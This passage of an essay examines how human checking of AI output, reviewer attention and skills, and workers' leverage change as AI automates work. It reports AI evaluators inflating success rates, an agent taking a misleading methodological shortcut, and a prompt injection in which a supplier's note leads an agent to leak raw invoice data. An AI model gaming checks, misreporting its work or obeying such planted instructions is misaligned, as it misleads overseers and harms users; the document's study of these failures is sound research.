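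Some employees also hide how much they have automated. One executive found that staff wouldn't reveal that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. They had reason to be wary, since 55% of the AI uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output and only 7% directly helped employees. A company can't easily reorganise around automation it doesn't know about, so a task may still appear to need a person after AI has taken over most of it.

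Companies sometimes add a human step when they reorganise. Junior lawyers used to learn by writing first drafts of some legal documents that AI can now draft, and law firms have responded by having them review AI drafts with senior lawyers. This involves more people than the drafts alone require, but it lasts only as long as the firm is willing to pay for the training.

Anthropic's earlier survey, *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, found that 46% of leaders named integration with existing systems as a challenge, 42% named data access and quality, and 39% named managing change. These problems can delay automation even when AI can do the work, but they mostly affect established companies. Independent telephone companies used Strowger's automatic switches well before AT&T did, especially in rural exchanges where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock. Huxiu reports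 that a startup in Anthropic's study would need four times as many employees without AI. A company like that has few old systems to replace, so it can start without some of the human steps that an established competitor still relies on.

Competition from such companies might force established ones to change faster than AT&T had to. Feigenbaum and Gross are cautious about this, because competitors would have split the telephone market and left each company with less call revenue to pay for the machines. That matters less for AI software, which a firm can often rent as needed instead of buying equipment for every exchange. The delay is therefore likely to be shorter than AT&T's in work that mainly involves handling information, though firms may still take years where they must also change equipment, contracts and customers' habits.

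## When the remaining task is checking AI output

Companies that use AI to write drafts, code and forecasts often leave people to check the results. Of the tasks left to people, checking is the closest to oversight, because the checker sees some of what the system does, has to judge it and, if allowed to reject it, can stop at least that piece of work. Faster AI also produces more to check, so checking looks like a task people could keep for a long time.

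*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) builds a model of jobs around this idea. (Gan is not the Gans who co-wrote *O-Ring Automation*.) Execution means producing a first version of something, such as a draft or an estimate, and evaluation means deciding whether it is correct and fit for use. AI replaces people mainly in execution, so jobs with more execution lose more human work. In Gan's illustration, a 10% fall in the demand for human execution reduces total human labour by 7.5% in a job that is 60% execution and by 5.7% in one that is 40% execution.

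Gan's model assumes that a fixed fraction of evaluation work stays with people however capable AI becomes, on the grounds that nobody can fully delegate certification, liability and responsibility for a judgement. Employment data don't settle whether this assumption is right. Gan scored all 19,265 task statements in O*NET for how much execution they involve, and found that execution-heavy white-collar occupations had grown more slowly in every period examined since 2012. But the pattern didn't change after 2022, when generative AI spread, and it mostly reflects differences between broad families of occupations.

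### Why a firm may profit from skipping the check

A pharmacy has to fill a bottle before selling it, but it can sell the bottle without checking it, and most of the time the patient will be fine. Without the check, the pharmacy loses only the benefit of catching mistakes, so checking limits production only if someone insists on it.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having people verify the result. The cost to automate falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and AI systems draw on more accumulated knowledge, but the cost to verify falls slowly because people can only read and think so fast, and sometimes have to wait to see how a decision turns out. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between what AI can do and what people can afford to check the measurability gap, and they expect it to widen.

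As an invented example, suppose AI can do a piece of work for $100 and a person can check it for $10. If the cost of the AI's work halves every year and the cost of the check falls by 5% a year, then after five years the work costs about $3 and the check nearly $8. Skipping the check would save 9% of the total cost at the start and 71% after five years, which is Baumol's cost disease within a single product.

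Catalini and colleagues divide work into four zones according to the two costs.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does it cheaply | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| AI can't do it cheaply | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The first widely used AI products were mostly in the Safe Industrial Zone, since people could check a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds. Agents that carry out long, important tasks are harder to check, which moves more work into the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will still use AI for this work, because a firm keeps the money it saves by skipping checks while other people bear much of the harm.

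In the pharmacy example, the temptation to remove the pharmacist's check grows with volume. The check limited sales to 80 prescriptions a day. Removing it brought in an extra $100 a day when the rest of the pharmacy could fill 100 prescriptions, and an extra $1,600 a day when it could fill 400. Leaving aside the pharmacist's pay, the owner gains from selling everything unchecked as long as mistakes cost the pharmacy, on average, less than $1 per prescription at the lower volume or less than $4 at the higher one. The check is equally useful to each patient at both volumes.

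Suppose that 2% of unchecked prescriptions are wrong, or eight out of 400 a day, and that each mistake costs the pharmacy $20 and the patient $200. By dropping the check, the owner gains $1,440 a day ($1,600 in extra sales less $160 for mistakes), while patients lose $1,600. If the pharmacy had to pay for all of the harm, mistakes would cost it $4.40 per prescription and the owner would keep the check.

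The owner could also keep the pharmacist and sell the other 320 prescriptions unchecked. The pharmacist's job, pay and workload would be the same as when the pharmacy filled 100 prescriptions a day, so employment figures would not change, but the share of prescriptions checked would fall from 80% to 20%.

Catalini and colleagues expect that in many firms, people will eventually set the goals, AI will do the work, and a shrinking group of people will check the results and take responsibility for them. If that group can't keep up, measured output can still grow while undiscovered problems accumulate. A human bottleneck therefore doesn't force the firm to slow down, and the checkers have less control than their scarcity suggests.

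The paper also makes the stronger claim that society's capacity to verify strictly limits the value it gets from AI. This goes too far for ordinary products. If 98% of unchecked prescriptions are right, the patients who receive those get the right medicine even if nobody checks. The claim is more plausible where one fault can destroy more value than many successes create, as with the O-rings on the space shuttle.

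Firms also have some reasons of their own to check AI output. Catalini and colleagues expect trustworthy results to become a competitive advantage, with companies selling guaranteed outcomes and insuring customers against failures. This works best when customers can tell a checked product from an unchecked one, or when faults appear soon enough for them to claim on the guarantee. The paper recommends that governments make firms liable for harms to outsiders.

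### How the checked share falls

Gan gives a formula for the checked share:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V/(κG), up to a maximum of 1.

G is the number of outputs that AI and people produce. Machines check a share m of the work, at any volume, and people have to check the rest. V is the total human capacity for checking, and κ (kappa) is the amount of that capacity each output requires.

In Gan's example, machines can check 20% of the work, and people have enough capacity for half of their part. The checked share is

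0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

If the number of outputs doubles and human capacity stays the same, it falls to

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

Of 100 outputs at the start, people check 40, machines check 20, and 40 go unchecked. When the number of outputs doubles to 200, people still check 40 and machines check 40, so the number unchecked triples to 120.

The table continues the example and compares it with work that machines can mostly check.

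| Number of outputs | Checked share if m = 0.2 | Checked share if m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 90% |
| 2 times as many | 40% | 85% |
| 4 times as many | 30% | 83% |
| 10 times as many | 24% | 81% |

As the volume grows, the checked share approaches m, and human checking affects it less. A firm can prevent this by hiring checkers in proportion to output, though that gives up some of the savings from AI. Hiring may also become harder if firms take on fewer of the juniors who would have learned to check. Spending less time on each check is cheaper. It lowers κ and raises the checked share, but each check may catch less.

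Gan presents the formula as a description of capacity only. It doesn't account for how often unchecked outputs are faulty or how people choose what to check. If reviewers can recognise the riskiest tenth of the outputs and concentrate on those, leaving most outputs unchecked may do little damage.

Gan looked for signs of this pressure at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference where researchers review one another's papers. The number of reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, so by a simple count the share of work being checked hasn't fallen. But reviews have become shorter since their length peaked in 2022, and reviewers have become less confident in their judgements.

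We would expect that pattern if the conference maintained the number of reviews and let each one get thinner. Less experienced reviewers or changes to the review form could also explain it, and submissions may have grown because there are more researchers, regardless of AI. A conference can also recruit reviewers from among its authors, so its capacity tends to grow with its workload, whereas a company that doubles its number of agents doesn't gain any reviewers.

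Gan also compared papers based on proofs with papers based on benchmarks (standard performance tests). If mechanical checking relieves the pressure, reviews might stay more reliable for one kind than for the other. Gan found no difference between the two in how the relationship between review scores and later citations had changed. Gan expected none, since ICLR's reviewers read both kinds of paper, so the result is weak evidence about whether mechanical checks help.

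### Attention inside Anthropic

Anthropic's study of its own workforce shows how far agents' output can exceed what people read. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the company's agents can produce. The company averaged six agent hours for each employee hour, and the ratio was 19 to 1 in its research organisation, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the study.

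These ratios depend on generous definitions. An hour in which one session runs ten agents in parallel counts as ten hours. The researchers also assumed a 40-hour work week. If employees actually worked 50 hours, the ratio of six would fall to 4.8. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that the researchers left out waits of more than 30 minutes, so some shorter waits may count as agent work. But the August figure leaves out agents that run entirely on their own, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, and people are least likely to be watching those agents.

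To estimate how much reading the agents' output creates, the researchers converted it into words and assumed that people read 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026) gives the results by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

| Department | Hours to read one person's weekly agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
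| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Non-technical employees overall would need about half the working week to read everything. An engineer who read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of the output.

Reading time is a poor estimate of checking time and can be too high or too low. Much of what agents write is intermediate work that nobody needs to read, and an engineer can test a program without studying every line. But people often need much longer to judge a passage than to read it, and some faults don't appear in the text at all, like the faked images of a 3D model in the Remote Labor Index.

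Press accounts also differ on what Anthropic's 80% figure for waiting measures. The page description of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article says that agents waiting for people caused 80% of *delays* in Claude sessions, but the article itself says that waiting took up 80% of the *elapsed time*. The second reading is probably right, because 박정환 and 华尔街见闻 also describe the figure as a share of the time in interactive sessions. If so, sessions were idle for about four hours for every hour an agent worked.

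It is unclear from these accounts whether the idle time includes nights, which could make a large difference. An agent that works for two hours and waits for half an hour is idle for 20% of the session. If the employee then goes home and answers the agent's next question 15 hours later, the figure rises to 89%. Hochstein points out that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost the company very little. The reading figures are therefore better evidence that people can't keep up than the 80% idle-time figure is.

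Employees have responded by using Claude to help manage their agents. This "meta-work" rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and Hochstein reports 29% for the infrastructure group. The figures come from an AI classifier that sorted 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, so they measure shares of sessions, not of working hours. When an April survey asked employees how AI had changed their daily work, a fifth of the answers described a shift from doing the work to managing Claudes.

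Some meta-work is writing standing instructions so that agents can continue without asking. In *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, Fortin (2026) reports that Anthropic's collection of these instructions grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. Fortin writes for Kin, a company that sells software for approving agents' actions, and recommends writing a standing instruction for any request the user always approves.

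This can be good for oversight, because it saves attention for decisions that need it. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. But saving attention can also make approval a formality. When an app sends more than ten requests in a minute, Kin's software groups the rest together, and the user settles them all with one answer. If the answer is yes, the user has approved every request in the group, even if they considered none of them separately.

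So far, Anthropic has found no sign that its code is getting worse. By August, engineers were submitting about five times as many changes to the company's code as in December 2025. Anthropic compared code that agents wrote with code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and part of the codebase. It found no significant difference in how much of the code people deleted or reversed within 90 days.

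This is reassuring about ordinary faults, but people can only reverse the faults they notice. If they check less, reversals may stay rare for that reason alone. Gan makes a similar point about retractions of scientific papers, which depend on how many papers are wrong, how many of the errors people detect, and how often journals then act.

Measuring checking directly would be more informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how well they oversee their agents' actions, and describes Anthropic's plan to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

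### When AI can check AI

Machines could do the checking too. In Gan's formula, better automatic checks raise m, and if m reaches 1, everything gets checked however much AI produces. But the formula doesn't distinguish weak checks from strong ones, and how much automatic checking helps depends on which faults it can find.

Some mechanical checks work very well. When a computer inverts a matrix, as in Jones's example, a second program can multiply the answer by the original matrix and check whether the result is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. This test doesn't depend on how the AI found the answer, so the AI can't pass by making the same mistake twice. The test works as well for a million matrices as for one, but it can't detect whether someone chose the wrong matrix to invert.

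Many other tests cover only part of what people want. A program can confirm every sum in a financial forecast that rests on outdated assumptions. Software tests cover only the cases their author thought of. If the same AI writes the program and the tests, the same misunderstanding of the request can appear in both, so that the program passes every test but does the wrong thing.

A second AI model can judge things that are hard to reduce to a fixed test, such as whether a report answers the question. It adds real checking capacity if it recognises the first model's faults. Catalini and colleagues warn that relying on AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because models can share blind spots.

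An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose AI produces 100 outputs, ten of which are faulty, and each AI check catches 90% of the remaining faults it can recognise. In one case, the checkers can recognise every fault. In the other, half the faults come from misunderstandings that all the models share, so no AI check catches them.

| AI checks of every output | Faults left if the models share no blind spots | Faults left if they share half |
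|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5.05 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5.005 |

One AI check is useful in both cases, but when the models share blind spots, further checks achieve almost nothing, and the firm may not realise it. If the firm tests the checker by planting faults of the kind the models recognise, it will measure a catch rate of 90% and expect one fault per 100 outputs to get through, when the true number is more than five times as high. Agreement among three models will look convincing even though it is no evidence about the mistakes they all make.

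A person might catch only 60% of faults but be equally good at catching both kinds. If the firm uses one AI check and this person then checks a random 20% of the outputs that passed, 4.84 faults remain, fewer than if a second AI had checked everything. A mediocre checker who makes different mistakes can therefore be more useful than another copy of a good one. The advantage disappears if the person misses the same faults as the models, for instance because they all rely on the same incorrect document.

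The AI evaluators in the Remote Labor Index reported inflated success rates, so a company that relied on them would have accepted a great deal of bad work. The evaluators may also have struggled with the software, so it's unclear from those rates how much of the problem came from shared blind spots.

Human spot checks would help a firm find out how reliable its AI checkers are. With 10,000 outputs at the rates in the example, a person who checked a fifth of what the AI passed would find about 66 faults, compared with about 12 if the AI checker were as good as the firm believed. The difference would alert the firm to the shared blind spots, provided someone compared the numbers and had the authority to act on them.

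This kind of checking doesn't have to grow with production. A random sample of 2,000 estimates the fault rate about as accurately for a million outputs as for 10,000, so a small group of people could keep measuring a system's average quality while the share of outputs they read fell towards zero. But they would be much less likely to stop a particular mistake. If AI makes one disastrous error in every 100,000 outputs, a sample of 2,000 would include one only about 2% of the time.

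## Whether human reviewers notice errors and keep their skills

The checked share measures how much of the output people review, not how many errors they find. A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve something wrong, and people tend to check less carefully when the system is usually right.

### Why better output can get a weaker check

The numbers in this example are invented. At first, AI produces 100 outputs, 5% of them are faulty, and a reviewer catches 80% of the faults. Later, a better system produces 1,000 outputs and only 1% are faulty, but the reviewer now catches 40% of the faults.

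| | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Faulty outputs | 5 | 10 |
| Faults caught | 4 | 4 |
| Faults missed | 1 | 6 |
| Outputs checked per fault caught | 25 | 250 |

Each accepted output is now less likely to be faulty (0.6% instead of 1%), so the average customer is better off. But six faults get through instead of one, which matters more if a single fault can do great damage. The reviewer catches four faults in both cases and cannot notice the change.

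The fall from 80% to 40% is an assumption, but even a reviewer who carefully weighed the time spent checking against the time lost to errors would check less as errors became rarer. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), looking up one line of a draft about company accounts takes 3 minutes, looking up everything takes 27 minutes, and a missed error wastes 10 hours. A full check therefore saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 minutes divided by 600).

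In the paper's test of an AI reviewer under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. At those rates, the cheapest policy is one lookup when about 1.6% to 5.9% of drafts are faulty, and no check when fewer are. The rates come from only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, and people may do better or worse. But the same trade-off applies to anyone whose time costs money, and it is worse if the reviewer's employer doesn't bear the full cost of a missed error.

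Objecting also becomes less rewarding, because a larger share of the objections are mistaken. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to verify an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, a reviewer checking 1,000 outputs, ten of them faulty, would raise about four correct objections and 99 mistaken ones. Somebody would have to deal with all of them, and colleagues might soon stop taking the reviewer seriously.

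The experts caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest. They often recognised that something was wrong with the AI's ratings but rarely changed their own. A firm that records only final decisions would miss some of what its reviewers notice.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably.

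Professional training doesn't prevent over-reliance on automated systems. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots followed faulty prompts or failed to act on problems the system had missed. Error rates were around 55%, even when the pilots had the information they needed to catch the error.

Approval fatigue has a different cause, which is the number of requests. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve so many requests from an agent that they stop paying close attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions went through automatically, for instance because the user had turned on a mode that allows everything. Without automatic approval, a user could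 face hundreds of prompts in one session.

In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. Because the researchers collected reports of harm, their figures don't measure how often a prompt prevented it.

People who carefully check one kind of AI output may approve another with little review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. Perhaps people who use agents heavily both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the survey can't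 confirm that. It also relied on developers' own accounts of their behavior.

Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, they shifted from gates to switches. That may be better oversight than answering every prompt, if they watch closely enough to know when to interrupt.

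Poor review could also affect later versions of the system. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, a system may learn to produce what tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. They don't show that this has happened.

### When reviewers do better

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch more problems when they can see how an action came about. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name are acceptable, so a reviewer can't detect the problem from the request alone. The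 fault comes from an earlier step, as in Demirer and colleagues' AI chains.

Each of 80 volunteers used one of four versions of the approval screen to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
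| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers who had more information made far fewer unsafe approvals and only slightly fewer safe ones. Organising the facts may have helped further, but the evidence for this is weaker. After adjustment, the last version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Only 20 people used each version, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

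Real reviewers would probably do worse. The participants made only 12 decisions, and half the requests were unsafe, so they had little chance to get bored or start assuming that every request was safe. Even so, those with the best screen approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Careful review also takes longer. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests take nearly two hours, compared with 54 minutes using the short description.

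Review can work very well when reviewers know the subject and look at how the system reached its answer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that tested agents on the kind of work it does. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its figures were close enough to the correct ones to pass, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded.

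When the researchers examined the AI's method, they found that it had used a single fly, whose speed happened to be close to the average, to represent the whole group. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Checking the final numbers could not have revealed the problem, and the same shortcut could easily have given a wrong answer with another group of flies.

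The same researcher could quickly check another task by graphing the positions of a walking fly's left and right legs. The legs alternate, so the graph should show two lines rising and falling in opposite phase. If it doesn't, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. But the graph can still look right when an agent has shifted every label by one video frame, so even an expert needs more than one check.

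These scientists had time to investigate because they were studying the agents, but ordinary users have much less time. Passi and Singh mention a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 250 words a minute.

Passi and Singh list four things overseers need: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and the ability to intervene in time. They found that companies building agents tend to provide ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, but neglect the knowledge and observation that overseers need to tell when they should intervene.

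They also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. The example with 1,000 outputs illustrates the same concern. However, their fieldwork doesn't measure how complacency changes with reliability.

### What happens without practice

The laboratory's scientists recognised the wrong method because they knew how to do the analysis themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation* argued that automation can take this ability away from the people who supervise it. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, which leaves them least prepared to step in when it matters most.

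Losing awareness and losing skill are different problems. Within a single session, a competent person can lose track of what an agent is doing, and better displays may help them keep track. Skill fades over a longer period, and a display can't replace it.

Some of the most direct evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced this kind of AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies done without AI in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They then compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after.

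*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that that share fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients, the season or some other trend might explain the result. The association remained after adjustment for several differences.

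Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
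|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unassisted detection over three years. But the doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

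The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they appear to. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once people stop using AI. Their study was also too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a true fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

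None of these studies measured whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. The doctors also still got a lot of practice, since they guided the camera and looked at every image. Someone who hands a whole task to an agent practises much less, so the mixed results from colonoscopy are only a rough guide to how that person's skills would change.

### Where the next reviewers come from

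Even if today's reviewers keep their skills, they will eventually retire. Reviewers have usually learned to judge work by doing it as juniors, and AI now does much of that work.

Gan describes this with two equations. The first is for one person's skill at evaluation, v:

v(t+1) = (1 − δ₁) × v(t) + Φ(λ × x(t)).

Here t is the period, δ₁ is the fraction of skill lost in each period, and x is the amount of execution work people do. Φ converts that practice into skill, and λ is a scaling factor. If AI takes over all the execution, x falls to zero. Unless people have some other way to practise, they lose skill every period and gain none, which is Bainbridge's argument in mathematical form.

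The second equation is for the number of senior evaluators, S:

S(t+1) = (1 − δ₂) × S(t) + μ × N(t−L).

In Gan's model, the number of seniors depends on how many people start out (N), how long they take to become senior (L), how many of them do (determined by μ), and the fraction of seniors who leave each period (δ₂). If firms hire fewer juniors today, the number of seniors isn't affected until L periods later. It then moves gradually toward a new long-run level. In Gan's illustration, where 3.3% of seniors leave each year, the remaining gap halves about every 21 years.

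For example, suppose a profession has 1,000 senior evaluators, people take ten years to become senior, and firms permanently halve their hiring of juniors. The profession still has 1,000 seniors after ten years and about 750 after 31, and the number gradually approaches 500. Firms could therefore cut junior hiring for a decade without seeing any shortage of seniors, and training replacements would then take another decade.

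Anthropic's hiring shows how such a change might begin. Wilmers and colleagues report that the share of juniors fell from 27% to 9% among the company's new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% among its technical staff since early 2025. Hiring managers increasingly wanted autonomy and judgement, which juniors have had less time to develop.

These figures are shares, and Token Runner notes that the company tripled in size. If its technical teams grew at the same rate, it would now have about twice as many junior technical staff. The falling share of juniors therefore doesn't show that there will be fewer future reviewers. Anthropic also sells the AI in question. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian report in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing.

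Evidence from other firms also leaves the cause uncertain. Gan cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment at companies that advertised for people to integrate generative AI fell by about 9% relative to other firms. Slower hiring explained most of the fall, while senior employment showed no break in its trend. But Lambert and Schindler found that occupations exposed to AI also tend to be suited to remote work, and that accounting for remote work often removed the apparent effect of AI on hiring.

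Catalini and colleagues call the loss of entry-level practice the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a second problem, the "Codifier's Curse", in which experts turn their own knowledge into data that trains their replacements. Something similar happens in Farboodi, Koh and Xia's model, where people produce training data simply by doing their jobs. Recording experts' knowledge doesn't have to weaken oversight, because a firm can also use that knowledge to build better automatic checks. But having the knowledge on record gives the firm less reason to keep the experts, who may be the only people able to recognise a new kind of fault.

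AI might also help train reviewers. Catalini and colleagues expect practice on simulated cases to help people master skills faster. A little evidence comes from colonoscopy training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with and without AI, and found that those trained with AI did better in their later independent work. The study used past records of only six people, who had still performed the procedure themselves during training.

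The prediction that evaluators will later be lost is untested. Gan's employment data end in 2025, too soon for juniors who were never hired to be missing from senior ranks. Even a fall in the number of seniors would not confirm the whole theory, because any shortage of juniors eventually causes such a fall. Researchers would also need to show that each senior reviewer had become less skilled because of lost practice.

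### Remedies and their evidence

Mitchell and colleagues propose many ways to keep reviewers attentive and skilled. They draw mostly on research about earlier kinds of automation and haven't tested the whole set on people who oversee agents.

A good way for a firm to measure review is to plant known errors in AI output and see whether reviewers catch them. *EduPanel* arrived at its 44% this way. But the result depends on which errors the firm plants. *EduPanel* would have measured 55% if it had planted only the largest errors.

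Planted errors might also keep people alert by making faults less rare. In the example with 1,000 outputs and ten real faults, planting 40 more would raise the fault rate from 1% to 5%. If the reviewer then caught 80% again, only two real faults would get through instead of six. The firm could remove any planted faults the reviewer missed, because it would know where they were. It is unknown whether reviewers would recover their earlier catch rate, and they would spend much of their effort finding faults the firm had planted.

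Another option, which some agents use, is to ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as one way to reduce fatigue. However, Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat a plan as a reliable account of what the agent will do, and Passi and Singh point out that agents often change their plans as they work.

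A firm could instead use software to show people only the riskiest actions. Suppose it selected 100 of the 1,000 outputs, containing eight of the ten faults. A reviewer who caught 80% of those eight would miss between three and four of the original ten, instead of six, while checking a tenth as many outputs. According to the same paper, this kind of screening is the only approach claimed to offer both strong security and little fatigue, but no product had adopted it.

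Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence that such software is feasible. Their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their own tests. When they let it block actions, the rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. No human reviewers took part in this test, so the software provided all of that protection. If people saw only the actions the monitor selected, they would never see a dangerous one it missed.

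Reviewers could also record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. But the firm then saves much less time by using AI, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

To preserve skills, Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between work with AI and work without it, and the World Economic Forum article similarly points to pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot. But in the colonoscopy studies, the Polish doctors were already doing some procedures with AI and some without, and they found fewer adenomas in the procedures without AI. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether for a time and showed no clear loss. Longer periods of unassisted work may therefore protect skills better than switching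 back and forth, but neither study compared the two.

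## Whether being needed gives workers power over AI

A reviewer who spots a fault in AI output still has to get the firm to act on it. If the firm can't produce anything without its reviewers, their threat to stop work might be enough. Whether they can use that threat depends on how easily the firm can replace them, and what they gain from it depends on what they ask for.

### The case that it does

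Governments and employers have treated people well partly because they depended on them. A government that needs soldiers has to keep enough people willing to fight. A government funded by taxes on wages benefits when its people are healthy, educated and employed. Factory owners have to offer terms that enough workers will accept. These incentives apply to rulers and owners who aren't kind, and they give some protection even to people who can't vote.

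Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what happens as this dependence fades. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), people influence the economy, culture and the state both deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and simply because these systems need people to function. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human work and thinking.

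The losses can then reinforce each other. If companies earn most of their income without employees, they can spend some of it on persuading politicians and the public to let AI do more, and a government that gets its revenue from those companies has less to lose by agreeing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence this way, without the sudden AI takeover described in most such warnings. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička summarises the political result as an effective bureaucracy run by AI, in which citizens have no democratic role.

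The military is the clearest example of the power workers could lose to automation. McKernon and Shovelain point out in *Keep humans in the loop* that a military with autonomous weapons depends less on its members' willingness to take part. They would therefore prefer remote-controlled drones, whose pilots can still refuse an order, to fully automated ones, and they suggest the same preference to readers who dislike both.

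However, their advice about which jobs to keep differs from what the weak-link argument suggests. They picture an organisation as a network and would keep the people who connect many others, because those people see who might get hurt and can object. They consider solitary tasks, such as machine maintenance, less risky to automate. But maintenance can easily be a weak link, since a factory stops when its machines break.

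### Replies to the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that people would stop earning wages but doubts that all of them would lose power. The income would go to the machines' owners, who by default are human. If AI systems earned wages too, competition among copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax them. Government leaders and company heads would also keep their formal authority. The notes therefore predict that a small group of people would hold power, unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their owners didn't intend.

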